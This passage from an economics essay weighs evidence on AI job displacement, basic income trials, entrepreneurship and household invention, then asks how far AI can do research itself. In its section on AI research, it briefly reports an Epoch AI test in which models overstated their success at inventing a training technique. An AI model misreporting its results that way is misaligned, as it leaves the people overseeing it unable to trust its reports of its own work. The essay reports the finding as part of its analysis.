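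Cai and colleagues quote Sam Altman's prediction of a "one-person billion dollar company". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, analysed more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because more people launched products alone, but teams continued to dominate the highest rankings. Votes in the first days after a launch are a rough guide to quality, and a product on the site may not have a firm behind it. Still, these results suggest that counting founders will overstate how much innovation has increased.

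### Whether the founders are the people who lost their jobs

The most direct evidence comes from people who worked at startups, since they should be better placed than most to start one. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees. It compared them by how much of their staff's work AI could do when ChatGPT appeared. A startup where AI could do all of that work would have cut employment by about 7.5 percent. The typical startup, where AI could do less of it, cut employment by about 3 percent.

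The cuts came from more people leaving rather than from less hiring, and they fell mainly on junior staff and on people who did the work rather than managed it. About half of those who left took around six months to find another job, and many moved to lower-paid work. The number who left to start a firm barely rose. Even at fully exposed startups, the estimated increase was 1.5 percent of the normal departure rate, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

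New firms replaced the lost jobs. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, the number of startups founded each quarter rose by about 6 percent more than elsewhere, and total startup employment barely changed. But the share of managerial and senior jobs rose by half a percentage point. A laid-off junior tester gains little when a new company hires a senior engineer.

The founders' career histories also suggest that most were not displaced. Bena and colleagues found career records for the founders of about a third of the startups they studied. After generative AI spread, founders in exposed categories were more likely to have come from the fastest-growing tenth of employers, and no more likely to have come from the tenth that were shrinking most. They were also no more likely to take a pay cut when they started the firm. Bena and colleagues conclude that new opportunities attracted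 these founders, rather than poor prospects forcing them out.

This is fairly strong evidence about startups that investors might notice, but it doesn't rule out some people having started businesses because they lost their jobs. A growing company can still dismiss the people whose work AI now does, and Crunchbase is unlikely to list a former copywriter who now works alone from home.

Experience also separates the two groups. *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship* (Yan and Zhou, 2026) uses the online career profiles of about 950,000 Americans to compare people who had worked in industries that use AI heavily with people from other industries, before and after ChatGPT's release. Among those who had been researchers, engineers or software developers, the number starting a first firm each quarter rose by 26 per 100,000 people, an increase of about half the usual rate. Among everyone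 else, the change was not significant.

The effect was close to zero for researchers and engineers with less than 5 years of experience, and strongest for those with 5 to 14. So AI encouraged mid-career technical people to start firms, while the startup staff who lost their jobs were mostly junior. However, Yan and Zhou found that people outside research who had founded a firm before also began founding firms again, and sooner than the researchers did. Having run a business may matter as much as technical training. Yan and Zhou identified founders by job titles such as "owner" and "chief executive", so not all of the founders they counted were innovators.

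The two groups are most likely to overlap in the technology industry, which Bao, Lou and Sun (2025) studied in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurial Entry*. Bena and colleagues write that AI may have pushed displaced people in that industry into starting firms. This would fit Hacamo and Kleiner's results, because laid-off software engineers tend to have degrees, high earnings and useful contacts. It need not conflict with Gupta and colleagues' findings either, since most of the people who lost their jobs in that study were junior.

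How much forced founders could add therefore depends on who is displaced. If a million displaced workers responded as Hacamo and Kleiner's graduates did to a 10-point rise in unemployment, 21,000 more of them would start a firm. If 6 percent of those firms obtained a patent, as in that sample, about 1,260 would have patents. That would make up for a good part of the inventions lost through displacement. But if the million responded like the staff who left AI-exposed startups, the number would be close to zero. Most cashiers and support workers have less money and fewer contacts than either group. A guaranteed income might make founding a firm less risky for them, but it would not give them the technical experience that Yan and Zhou's new founders had.

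## What people do with free time and an income that does not depend on work

People with a guaranteed income and no job might found firms, but they might also study, invent things at home or do unpaid research. In January 2016 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now heads the AI company OpenAI, announced a study of whether people would sit around playing video games or create new things (Y Combinator, *Basic Income*). By April he had suggested on the Freakonomics podcast that perhaps 90 percent of people would smoke pot and play video games, but that if the other 10 percent created new products, services and wealth, basic income would still be "a huge net-win" (quoted by Slashdot).

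### What the ten percent would have to do

The share of people who create something does not show whether a basic income increases total contributions, because some of them would have created it anyway, and some of those who stop work would have contributed something in their jobs. The figures in the table are invented, and every contribution counts equally. In each row, a million workers receive a basic income, 900,000 give up work and create nothing, and 100,000 create something.

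| Creators who would have created anyway | New creators | Contributions lost from people who stop work | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 | +70,000 |
| 60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | +20,000 |
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | −20,000 |

Altman's 10 percent holds in all three rows, but in the last one the basic income reduces progress.

The economy would also lose what the 900,000 used to produce. If that was worth $50,000 each, the loss is $45 billion a year, and each of the 100,000 creators would have to add $450,000 a year to make up for it. If innovators keep only 2.2 percent of the surplus they create, as Nordhaus estimated, a creator who earned about $10,000 a year from a new product would be adding that much. But many of the 100,000 might produce things that hardly anyone wants.

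The calculation favors Altman more if machines have already taken the jobs. The basic income then didn't cause the lost output and contributions, and even a few new creators would be a gain. One Slashdot reader's question about who would still wait tables or collect the rubbish also matters less if machines can do that work. The remaining loss comes from some displaced people who would have found other work and contributed there, but don't look for it because they have an income.

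Altman has since said that he no longer believes in universal basic income as much as he once did, in an interview with The Atlantic quoted in JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* dates the interview to 30 April 2026. He objected that a fixed payment, though useful, gives people no share in the gains from AI. He preferred some form of collective ownership, perhaps of company shares or computing power, and worried that if AI stayed scarce, the rich would bid up its price. In a policy paper earlier that month, OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund and suggested moving taxes from labour to capital, as Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune.

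None of these reasons concerns whether people create things in their free time. Altman may even have become more hopeful about that. In September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that AI was bringing the revenge of the "idea guy", the would-be founder who has an idea but lacks the technical skill to build it. If he is right, free time should be more useful to an inventive person now than in 2016, although the University of Chicago dissertation on AI and new firms found no sign that AI had made up for skills that founders lacked.

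### Inventors with private incomes

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a historical argument for leisure in his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*. He wrote that the small leisure class of the past had no just claim to its advantages, but "contributed nearly the whole of what we call civilization", including the sciences. Famous examples include Henry Cavendish, the grandson of two dukes, who measured the density of the Earth in 1798, and Charles Darwin, who lived on family money and never needed a paid post. Gentlemen also took out many of the British patents that Hanlon counted.

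Russell knew how selective such a list is. He wrote that for one Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought of anything cleverer than fox-hunting and punishing poachers. In the same essay, he points out that landowners could be idle only because other people worked. Automation might remove that objection if machines did the work instead.

The gentlemen of leisure who made discoveries had much more than free time. Darwin, for example, had studied at Edinburgh and Cambridge, a Cambridge professor recommended him for the voyage of the Beagle, and his father paid his expenses. A displaced cashier might have as much free time as Darwin but lack his education, connections and family money. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, had few of these advantages either. He left school at about 14 and paid for his travels by selling the specimens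 he collected. His living depended on looking closely at thousands of insects and birds, so his work gave him the evidence for his idea. The leisure class may have discovered so much partly because almost nobody else had the schooling to compete with it.

Russell recommended a shorter working day for everyone, not unemployment for some. He imagined an invention that let pin makers produce twice as many pins in the same time, when no more pins were needed. Everyone in the trade could then work four hours a day instead of eight. He complained that in practice half the workers lose their jobs and the other half work as long as before, so the same amount of leisure causes misery. With a four-hour day for all, he expected at least 1 percent of people to spend their spare time on something of public importance. That is a tenth of Altman's share, and all of them would still have jobs.

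Some modern evidence suggests that voluntary free time of this kind leads people to start projects. *Slack Time and Innovation* (2018), by Ajay Agrawal, Christian Catalini and colleagues, used data from Kickstarter, a website where people raise money for creative projects and new products. It found that people started more projects there when top-ranked American colleges near them were on holiday. But students at top colleges are more like Darwin than like displaced clerks, and they know when the holiday will end.

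### Time without a job

Involuntary idleness looks very different. The classic study is *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, about an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. About three-quarters of its 478 families depended on unemployment relief. The researchers examined the village's records and asked people to write down what they did hour by hour.

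The number of books the villagers borrowed fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although they had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging for loans. Clubs and political groups also lost members. Many men wandered the main street, stopping often, and could hardly say how they had spent the day. The women, who still had households to run on much less money, were busy from morning to night.

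Poverty may explain much of this. Jahoda and colleagues sorted families by their outlook. Families they called unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings per adult or equivalent, compared with 30 for the resigned, 25 for those in despair and 19 for the apathetic. A family's outlook may also have affected its income, but the same people might have gone on reading if they had had a decent guaranteed income. Marienthal is therefore good evidence that free time alone is not enough, but weak evidence about what people do when they also have money.

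Time-use surveys, which ask people to account for a whole day, cover many more people, and in less desperate conditions. *Time Use During the Great Recession* (Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis, 2013) compared American states where working hours fell by different amounts between 2003 and 2010. About half of the lost working time went into leisure, mostly sleep and television, and about 30 percent into unpaid work at home, such as cooking and repairs. Job hunting took between 2 and 6 percent. For someone who lost a 40-hour job, these proportions would mean about 20 more hours of leisure a week, 12 more of unpaid work at home and at most two and a half of job hunting. Time spent on education also rose, but from a low level.

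There is also evidence about the video games Altman mentioned. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2021), Aguiar, Mark Bils and colleagues found that the working hours of American men in their twenties had fallen more than those of older men since the early 2000s, and that the younger men had shifted much of their leisure to gaming and other recreational computing. The economists think better games were one reason these men worked less, which would mean that part of the decline was voluntary.

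None of these surveys can rule out Altman's 10 percent, because they report averages. A tenth of a group could be building things even if the average person watched more television. A survey would also record designing a drone at home as a hobby. But if people without jobs commonly turned to inventing, the averages would probably show a larger rise in hobbies and study than they do.

### A thousand dollars a month

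The best test of what people do with a secure income is the trial Altman helped fund. He raised $60 million for it, including $14 million of his own. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities gave $1,000 a month, with no conditions, to 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois chosen at random from a group of 3,000. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the $1,000 payments raised it by about 40 percent.

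*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses surveys, state employment records and a time diary kept on a phone app to track the participants. By the end, 96 percent were still answering the main survey. The table gives the paper's estimates of the payment's effects.

| Outcome | Effect of $1,000 a month |
|---|---|
| Share in work | 3.9 percentage points lower |
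| Hours worked per week | 1.4 fewer |
| Individual income, not counting the payments | $1,800 a year lower |
| Average spell without work | 0.8 months longer, against 7.8 months |
| Hourly wage | No significant change; a rise of more than 60 cents ruled out |
| Started a business | No significant change; a rise of up to 2.6 percentage points possible |

Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did. Most of the freed time went to leisure, and the diaries rule out even a small increase in time spent on child care, job search or self-improvement. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities do not seem to have offset the fall in work.

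Supporters of cash payments read the trial more favourably. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* stresses that the payments helped people in their twenties to study. The revised paper more cautiously reports that participants in their twenties seemed to get somewhat more education, though the difference was not statistically significant, and that older participants got slightly less. JBizNews describes one recipient who could afford to take a pay cut for a job with better prospects. There were surely other such cases, but too few to show up in the paper's detailed measures of job quality.

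The payments made more people think about starting a business. At the end of the trial, 63 percent of recipients had an idea for one, compared with 57 percent of the control group, according to *Key Findings* (2024), a report by OpenResearch, which ran the research. Recipients were also more willing to take financial risks. But they were not significantly more likely to start a business, and the businesses they started were small. Some recipients printed T-shirts, and one bought a vending machine for an apartment block.

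Some groups may have gone further. By the third year, 43 percent of Black recipients had started or helped to start a business, compared with 34 percent of Black participants in the control group. For women the figures were 36 and 31 percent. OpenResearch's *How Unconditional Cash Transfers Filled The Gap* rightly calls the result for Black recipients exploratory, since comparing enough groups will turn up some differences by chance. The differences by household income are more telling. Recipients from poorer households were more interested in founding a business, while those from better-off households were more likely to buy materials for one. The thousand dollars a month seems to have helped people who already had other money to put into a business.

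Even on the most favourable estimate, the payments would be an expensive way to produce founders. Each recipient received $34,200 more than a member of the control group over three years. If that raised the share who started a business by 2.6 percentage points, each additional founder cost about $1.3 million, and few of them would have been innovators. The payments were meant to relieve poverty, however, and should be judged mainly on that. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report*, reviewed the American trials and came to a similar view, that an income paid to everyone is not an effective way to promote entrepreneurship.

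The trial barely tested Altman's claim, so it does little to refute it. Recipients worked 1.4 fewer hours a week on average, and most of that drop came from a few people who had no job at all. Employment fell by 3.9 percentage points, which is 39 of the 1,000 recipients. If 10 percent of those 39 had created a new product, that would have been about four people, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, which is far too small for the trial to detect. The trial does make it unlikely that large numbers of people with low incomes have good business ideas and need only $1,000 a month to carry them out.

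The trial also differs from a real basic income. Basic Income Earth Network's *Critique of Open Research Lab pilot* (2024) objects that only poorer people were eligible and that the recipients were scattered over 19 counties, about 50 in each. The trial therefore could not show what happens when a whole town has money to spend, or when several friends can afford to leave their jobs and try something together. The payments also stopped after three years, so a person who expected to need a job again in 2023 had good reason not to give one up in 2021. Recipients did look harder for work in the final year.

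Other trials suggest that a basic income doesn't always make people work less. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a research group in Washington, reviewed 30 randomised American trials with results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points, though only four of the trials had at least 500 recipients. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in theory, a guaranteed income could shorten the time people stay in jobs, because it lets them leave bad ones, or lengthen it, because it lets them hold out for ones they will want to keep. If most people keep working, a basic income reduces their contributions only slightly, but it also frees little time for inventing.

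### Insuring people who start a firm

A 2002 reform in France came closer to what displaced workers need. Before it, unemployed people who started a business generally gave up their benefits. Afterward, they could keep their right to benefits for up to three years in case the business failed, and could draw part of them while it earned little. *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (2020), by Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar and colleagues, studies the reform's effects by comparing industries where new firms usually start very small, as an unemployed person's firm would, with industries where they start larger.

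The reform led to many more new firms, as people who had been unwilling to take the risk before now started them. These firms were smaller at first than those founded before the reform, but they grew and survived about as well and were about as productive, and their founders had similar backgrounds and ambitions. This agrees with the evidence on forced founders that many capable people do not start businesses because they dislike risk.

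The new firms hardly added to total employment, because existing firms lost almost one job for every job the new ones created. But workers at the new firms produced more. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 jobs move from old firms, where each worker adds $60,000 a year to output, to new firms, where each adds $66,000. Output would rise by $6 million a year with no change in employment. The study can't show how much of the actual productivity gain came from new products or methods.

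The French result looks more encouraging than the American one, and much of the difference is probably due to who took part. The French founders had recently held jobs, so many would have had a trade, savings and former customers. The reform also removed a penalty that applied only to people who started a firm. A basic income has no such penalty, because it continues whether the firm succeeds or not. For people whose current benefits would stop if they opened a business, switching to a basic income of the same size might therefore have much the same effect as the French reform.

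The form of the support matters too. *From Unemployment to Self-Employment* (Gaillard and Kankanamge, 2026) models the American labour market to study schemes that help unemployed people work for themselves. In the model, a lump-sum payment mainly draws people with few skills into self-employment.

For someone thinking of starting a business, a job to go back to may be as valuable as cash. Canada extended job-protected leave to a year for women who gave birth after the end of 2000. Joshua Gottlieb, Richard Townsend and Ting Xu, in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?* (2022), compared mothers who gave birth before and after the cut-off date and found that the longer leave raised the share who became entrepreneurs by 1.9 percentage points. Many of the new businesses hired staff. The effect was concentrated among women with more education and money. It also depended on an employer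 keeping a job open, and displaced workers have no job to return to.

### Inventions made at home

Some people invent things without a firm or a laboratory. Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, surveyed 1,173 British adults with Jeroen de Jong and Stephen Flowers for *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2012). In the previous three years, 6.1 percent had created or improved a consumer product at home, equivalent to about 2.9 million people nationally. One had painted the two halves of a clock face in different colours so that a child could see whether it was past the hour or before it.

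Von Hippel, Susumu Ogawa and de Jong compared these results with surveys from two other countries in *The Age of the Consumer-Innovator* (2011). The last column counts the money people spent on their projects and the value of their time.

| Country | Adults who innovated at home in the past three years | Their yearly spending, compared with firms' research on consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.1% | 144% |
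| United States | 5.2% | 33% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 13% |

The spending figures measure people's effort but not its value. Very few of the British innovators protected their work with a patent or in any other way, and only 17 percent of their innovations spread to other people. So about 1 adult in 100 had made something that others took up, which happens to match Russell's figure.

These results weaken the case that displacement deprives society of inventors, because people who lose a job can still invent at home, and patent records miss nearly all of what they make. They also weaken Altman's case for a basic income. If 5 or 6 percent of people already create something every three years, many of his 10 percent would have done so without a basic income.

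Most of these inventors probably had jobs. A little under six in ten British adults were in work at the time, and many of the rest were retired. If employed people were as likely as others to innovate at home, about 1.7 million of the 2.9 million had jobs. The true number may be higher, because the surveys found that people with a degree or technical training were more likely to innovate, and they are also more likely to be employed. The projects typically took days rather than months, so lack of time can't have been the main thing stopping everyone else.

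A job can also teach people the skills they use in their free-time projects. In 2013 John Costik, a software engineer at an American supermarket chain, worked out how to send the readings from his young son's glucose monitor to the internet so he could check them from his desk. Other parents of children with diabetes improved the code and shared it for free as Nightscout, years before most patients could buy anything similar. A basic income would have given Costik more hours to work on it, but he had learned to write software by doing it for a living.

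## When AI displaces researchers and does research itself

AI can now write the kind of software that John Costik wrote for his son's glucose monitor. Power looms and automatic telephone exchanges mostly replaced people who had little chance of inventing anything. AI may replace people who would have gone on to innovate, which would do more harm to progress. But AI also does some of the research itself, which would reduce that harm.

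### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on whom AI is displacing comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026; first released in August 2025) follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026 and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI can do or help with. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as it did in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

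The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs more often than other young people. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or risen where people mostly use AI to help them do the tasks themselves.

Critics have suggested other causes, such as the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, which may have hurt the industries that hire graduates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring in particular would fall. Their latest figures support this, because the gap barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Rodgers and Kassens, whom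 they cite, point out that any general slowdown in hiring falls hardest on people who don't yet have a job. But the gap also appears in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, who start work at more similar times.

Education is a more serious problem for the study. Employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. Either the job market has worsened for graduates for some unrelated reason, or AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that a degree provides. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the overall divergence is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings an early warning rather than an estimate of what AI has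 caused.

### Few losses in the totals

Total employment shows hardly any effect. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) used government records of jobs gained and lost at American workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. Across 72 industries, existing workplaces lost an extra 1.1 percentage points of employment for each standard deviation of exposure to language models, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. New workplaces did not add more jobs in exposed industries.

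The two studies are compatible. Suppose 8 percent of an industry's workers are aged 22 to 25. If the industry employs 19 percent fewer of them than it otherwise would have, its total employment is only 1.5 percent lower, a difference too small for Esposito and Zhang to detect.

Esposito and Zhang also suggest why a real effect might stay hidden. In their model, a sudden 50 percent improvement in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, roughly the pace of adoption so far, hours never fall by more than 0.23 percent, because existing firms expand and new products create work in the meantime. They acknowledge that payroll data would look the same if AI had no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose Danish study they cite, ruled out effects greater than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI.

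Layoff counts are small too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out posts that firms never filled, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline. The monthly number has not risen steadily either, and fell from 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Construction jobs linked to data centres have risen 319,000 above trend since 2022, but few laid-off graphic designers will have taken these jobs, and each one ends when the building is finished.

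Among workers displaced from 2025 onwards, those whose old jobs were exposed to AI needed roughly one extra month to get back into work, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). For those under 35, the delay was about three weeks, which is probably too short to end many careers. But this comparison excludes graduates still looking for their first job.

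These numbers could rise quickly. Goldman thinks AI could displace one worker in 11, and expects the layoffs to come mainly in a recession, because firms have waited for downturns to make automation layoffs in the past (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Other employers would also be hiring less then, so more of the displaced workers would be out of work, and fewer would be able to develop the ideas they otherwise would have had.

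### Whether these are tomorrow's innovators

The young people missing from AI-exposed jobs differ from weavers and telephone operators in their education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on formal, written-down knowledge, such as mathematics, law or data analysis. Many inventors need that kind of knowledge.

Bell and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much this could raise p in the loss formula. About 21 in 10,000 Americans had patented by their early thirties, against 400 to 710 in 10,000 students at the ten most inventive colleges. If only a tenth of the young people firms did not hire had come from such colleges, and the rest were typical of their age group, about 59 in 10,000 would have become inventors, nearly three times the average.

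That is an upper bound on the loss, because graduates who can't find work in one industry can enter another. The exposed occupations also include customer service, where fewer inventors start out than in software development. The ADP records track jobs, so they do not show whether the missing young software developers are idle, studying, teaching or starting firms. The evidence on startups suggests that few of the displaced are starting firms. The overlap between displaced people and future innovators is probably greater than it was for weavers and operators, but nobody has measured it.

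### Mathematicians at the start of their careers

Graduate students in mathematics are training for research, so if AI discourages them, almost all the people it displaces are potential researchers. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

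The survey's organisers describe it as an informal temperature check. It spread through departmental email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It also measures expectations, so a student whose chance of staying has dropped from 60 to 50 percent counts as much as one who has already resigned. But nearly everyone answered before 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written results, and respondents may have become more pessimistic since.

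Respondents gave reasons that a model of displacement would leave out. One imagined a university administrator choosing between hiring a postdoc at $40,000 a year and buying $2,000 worth of AI use for a professor. Another recalled getting their first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could do those calculations now, but doing them gave the respondent a research project and a mentor. Ide's model describes this loss of novice training, and in this field the novices become researchers.

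Established mathematicians have more reason to be pleased. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Matt Baker calls AI "a fantastic tool" at this stage of his career, and he has used it to prove new theorems and write software. If professors produce more while students leave, mathematical output will rise for years before any shortage of experts appears. Some of those who leave will be useful elsewhere, and one respondent was considering research on AI safety.

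### AI as extra researchers

Whether such losses slow progress depends on how much of the work AI can take over. The simplest way to include AI in the idea production function is to count every system that does a researcher's work as another researcher, so S becomes the number of human researchers plus the number of such systems.

Suppose an economy has 1 million human researchers, and AI does the work of 9 million more. If a tenth of the humans leave, S falls by only 1 percent. With the exponents used earlier, long-run productivity ends up 0.3 percent lower, compared with 3.5 percent lower without AI. Growth also no longer depends on how many people can be trained as researchers. If AI made up nearly all of S and its contribution grew by 30 percent a year, productivity would eventually grow by about 10 percent a year, even with a shrinking human workforce.

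If AI does the research itself, replaceability is close to 1, so displacing researchers slows progress only slightly. This requires AI to do everything a researcher does.

### Tasks that still need people

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), explain why growth may remain limited even if most tasks are automated. They divide production, and likewise research, into many tasks, and assume that having plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. As machines take over a task, it becomes cheap and abundant. Spending then shifts to the tasks machines can't do, and these increasingly determine overall growth. William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s, observing that a string quartet needs as many players as it ever did while factories need fewer and fewer workers.

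A hypothetical laboratory illustrates the strictest case, where every project needs a fixed amount of each task. Each project takes 1,000 hours, and ten researchers have time for ten projects a year. AI then takes over the reading, programming and calculation, which make up 900 of the hours, but people still spend the other 100 choosing the question and checking the answer. The ten researchers can now finish 100 projects a year. Making the AI a thousand times faster would not raise that number, because the researchers' hours are the limit.

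The table compares this with an AI that finishes 90 whole projects a year without help, while the researchers keep doing their own ten.

| | Projects a year with ten researchers | With nine researchers | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| AI does 900 of the 1,000 hours | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| AI does 90 whole projects | 100 | 99 | 1 |

Both kinds of AI raise output tenfold. But where some tasks still need people, losing one researcher reduces output by as much as the whole laboratory used to produce. Displacing a researcher would therefore do more damage than before AI, and employers might still do it. A firm that wants only ten projects a year now needs one researcher and can dismiss the other nine. Society then loses up to 90 projects a year unless someone else hires those nine.

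Whether other displaced workers matter depends on which tasks remain. If the last 100 hours are spent interviewing patients or looking after laboratory equipment, many former clerks could learn to do that work, and leaving them idle would slow research. If the hours are spent deciding which questions are worth asking, few clerks could learn to do it. Research may also be held up by something other than labor, such as a scarce computer or a five-year drug trial. In that case, extra researchers, whether human or artificial, add little, and losing some does little harm.

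A bottleneck also need not last. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can continue at a steady rate if machines keep taking over a share of the remaining tasks. If AI took over a tenth of the remaining human hours in laboratory work every year, the number of projects each researcher could finish would grow by about 11 percent a year indefinitely. With the exponents used earlier, that is enough for productivity to grow by about 3.5 percent a year without adding researchers.

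### How well AI does research on AI

The companies that build AI use it in their own research, so bottlenecks should appear there early. In the autumn of 2026 the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI.

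If λ is 1 in the idea production function, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, AI's part of that speed-up is equivalent to hiring 80 percent more researchers. If λ is 0.5, the company would have needed more than three times as many researchers to get the same effect. Either way, AI's contribution is large, and no displaced worker could easily have made it instead.

The estimated acceleration is uncertain, however. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The most important finding here is that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026)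 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

One possible bottleneck is research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested part of it by letting either a model or a human expert decide which experiments to run on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The same AI programmer ran the experiments for both, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. They recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard for comparison.

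The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach a given score, and cost about 30 times as much. Because there were so few problems, the true ratio of computing times could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025. Models have therefore become much quicker at finding good experiments, but their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration.

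The experts in that test received a problem and a score to maximise, and the problems were designed to give quick feedback. AI does worse when it has to come up with the method itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training technique to match one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If the human technique had raised a score from 50 to 70, the AI's would have raised it to 53. The models also overstated their success, so somebody had to check their work, and such checking could remain a bottleneck.

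This test used only one human technique, a hard case, so it can't show how often AI would fail. But *IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger comparison, points in the same direction. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI systems with the papers that human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The systems were fairly good at finding the problems people would work on, but much worse at turning them into the specific approaches people chose. Human choices are an imperfect standard, because a proposal that nobody followed up might still have been good.

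Researchers do many things besides research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested the leading models on its staff's regular tasks, including planning projects and designing graphics. The best two scored 65 percent on average. If AI fails some necessary part of every project, the organisation still needs people on every project, so a score of 65 percent does not mean that AI could replace 65 percent of the staff.

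Together, these results fit the middle row of the laboratory table better than the last row. AI does a growing share of the hours of research work, including some that require judgement, and people still supply many of the new approaches. AI's share is changing fast, so a test from October 2026 may be a poor guide to what work remains for people in 2028.

### Proofs and understanding

In mathematics, AI has come closer to doing whole projects. Brandenberger and colleagues list the events of 2026 that led to their survey. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture on Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science. In September, it announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried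 a million-dollar prize. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error.

For a displaced mathematician who would have proved one of these theorems, replaceability was close to 1, but that does not hold for every theorem. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model behind the October release had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore made progress on about 9 percent of them. It would probably have solved more with more attempts.

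Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check a proof, and nobody has to build a factory or recruit patients. By contrast, chemists still have to test a drug that AI has designed.

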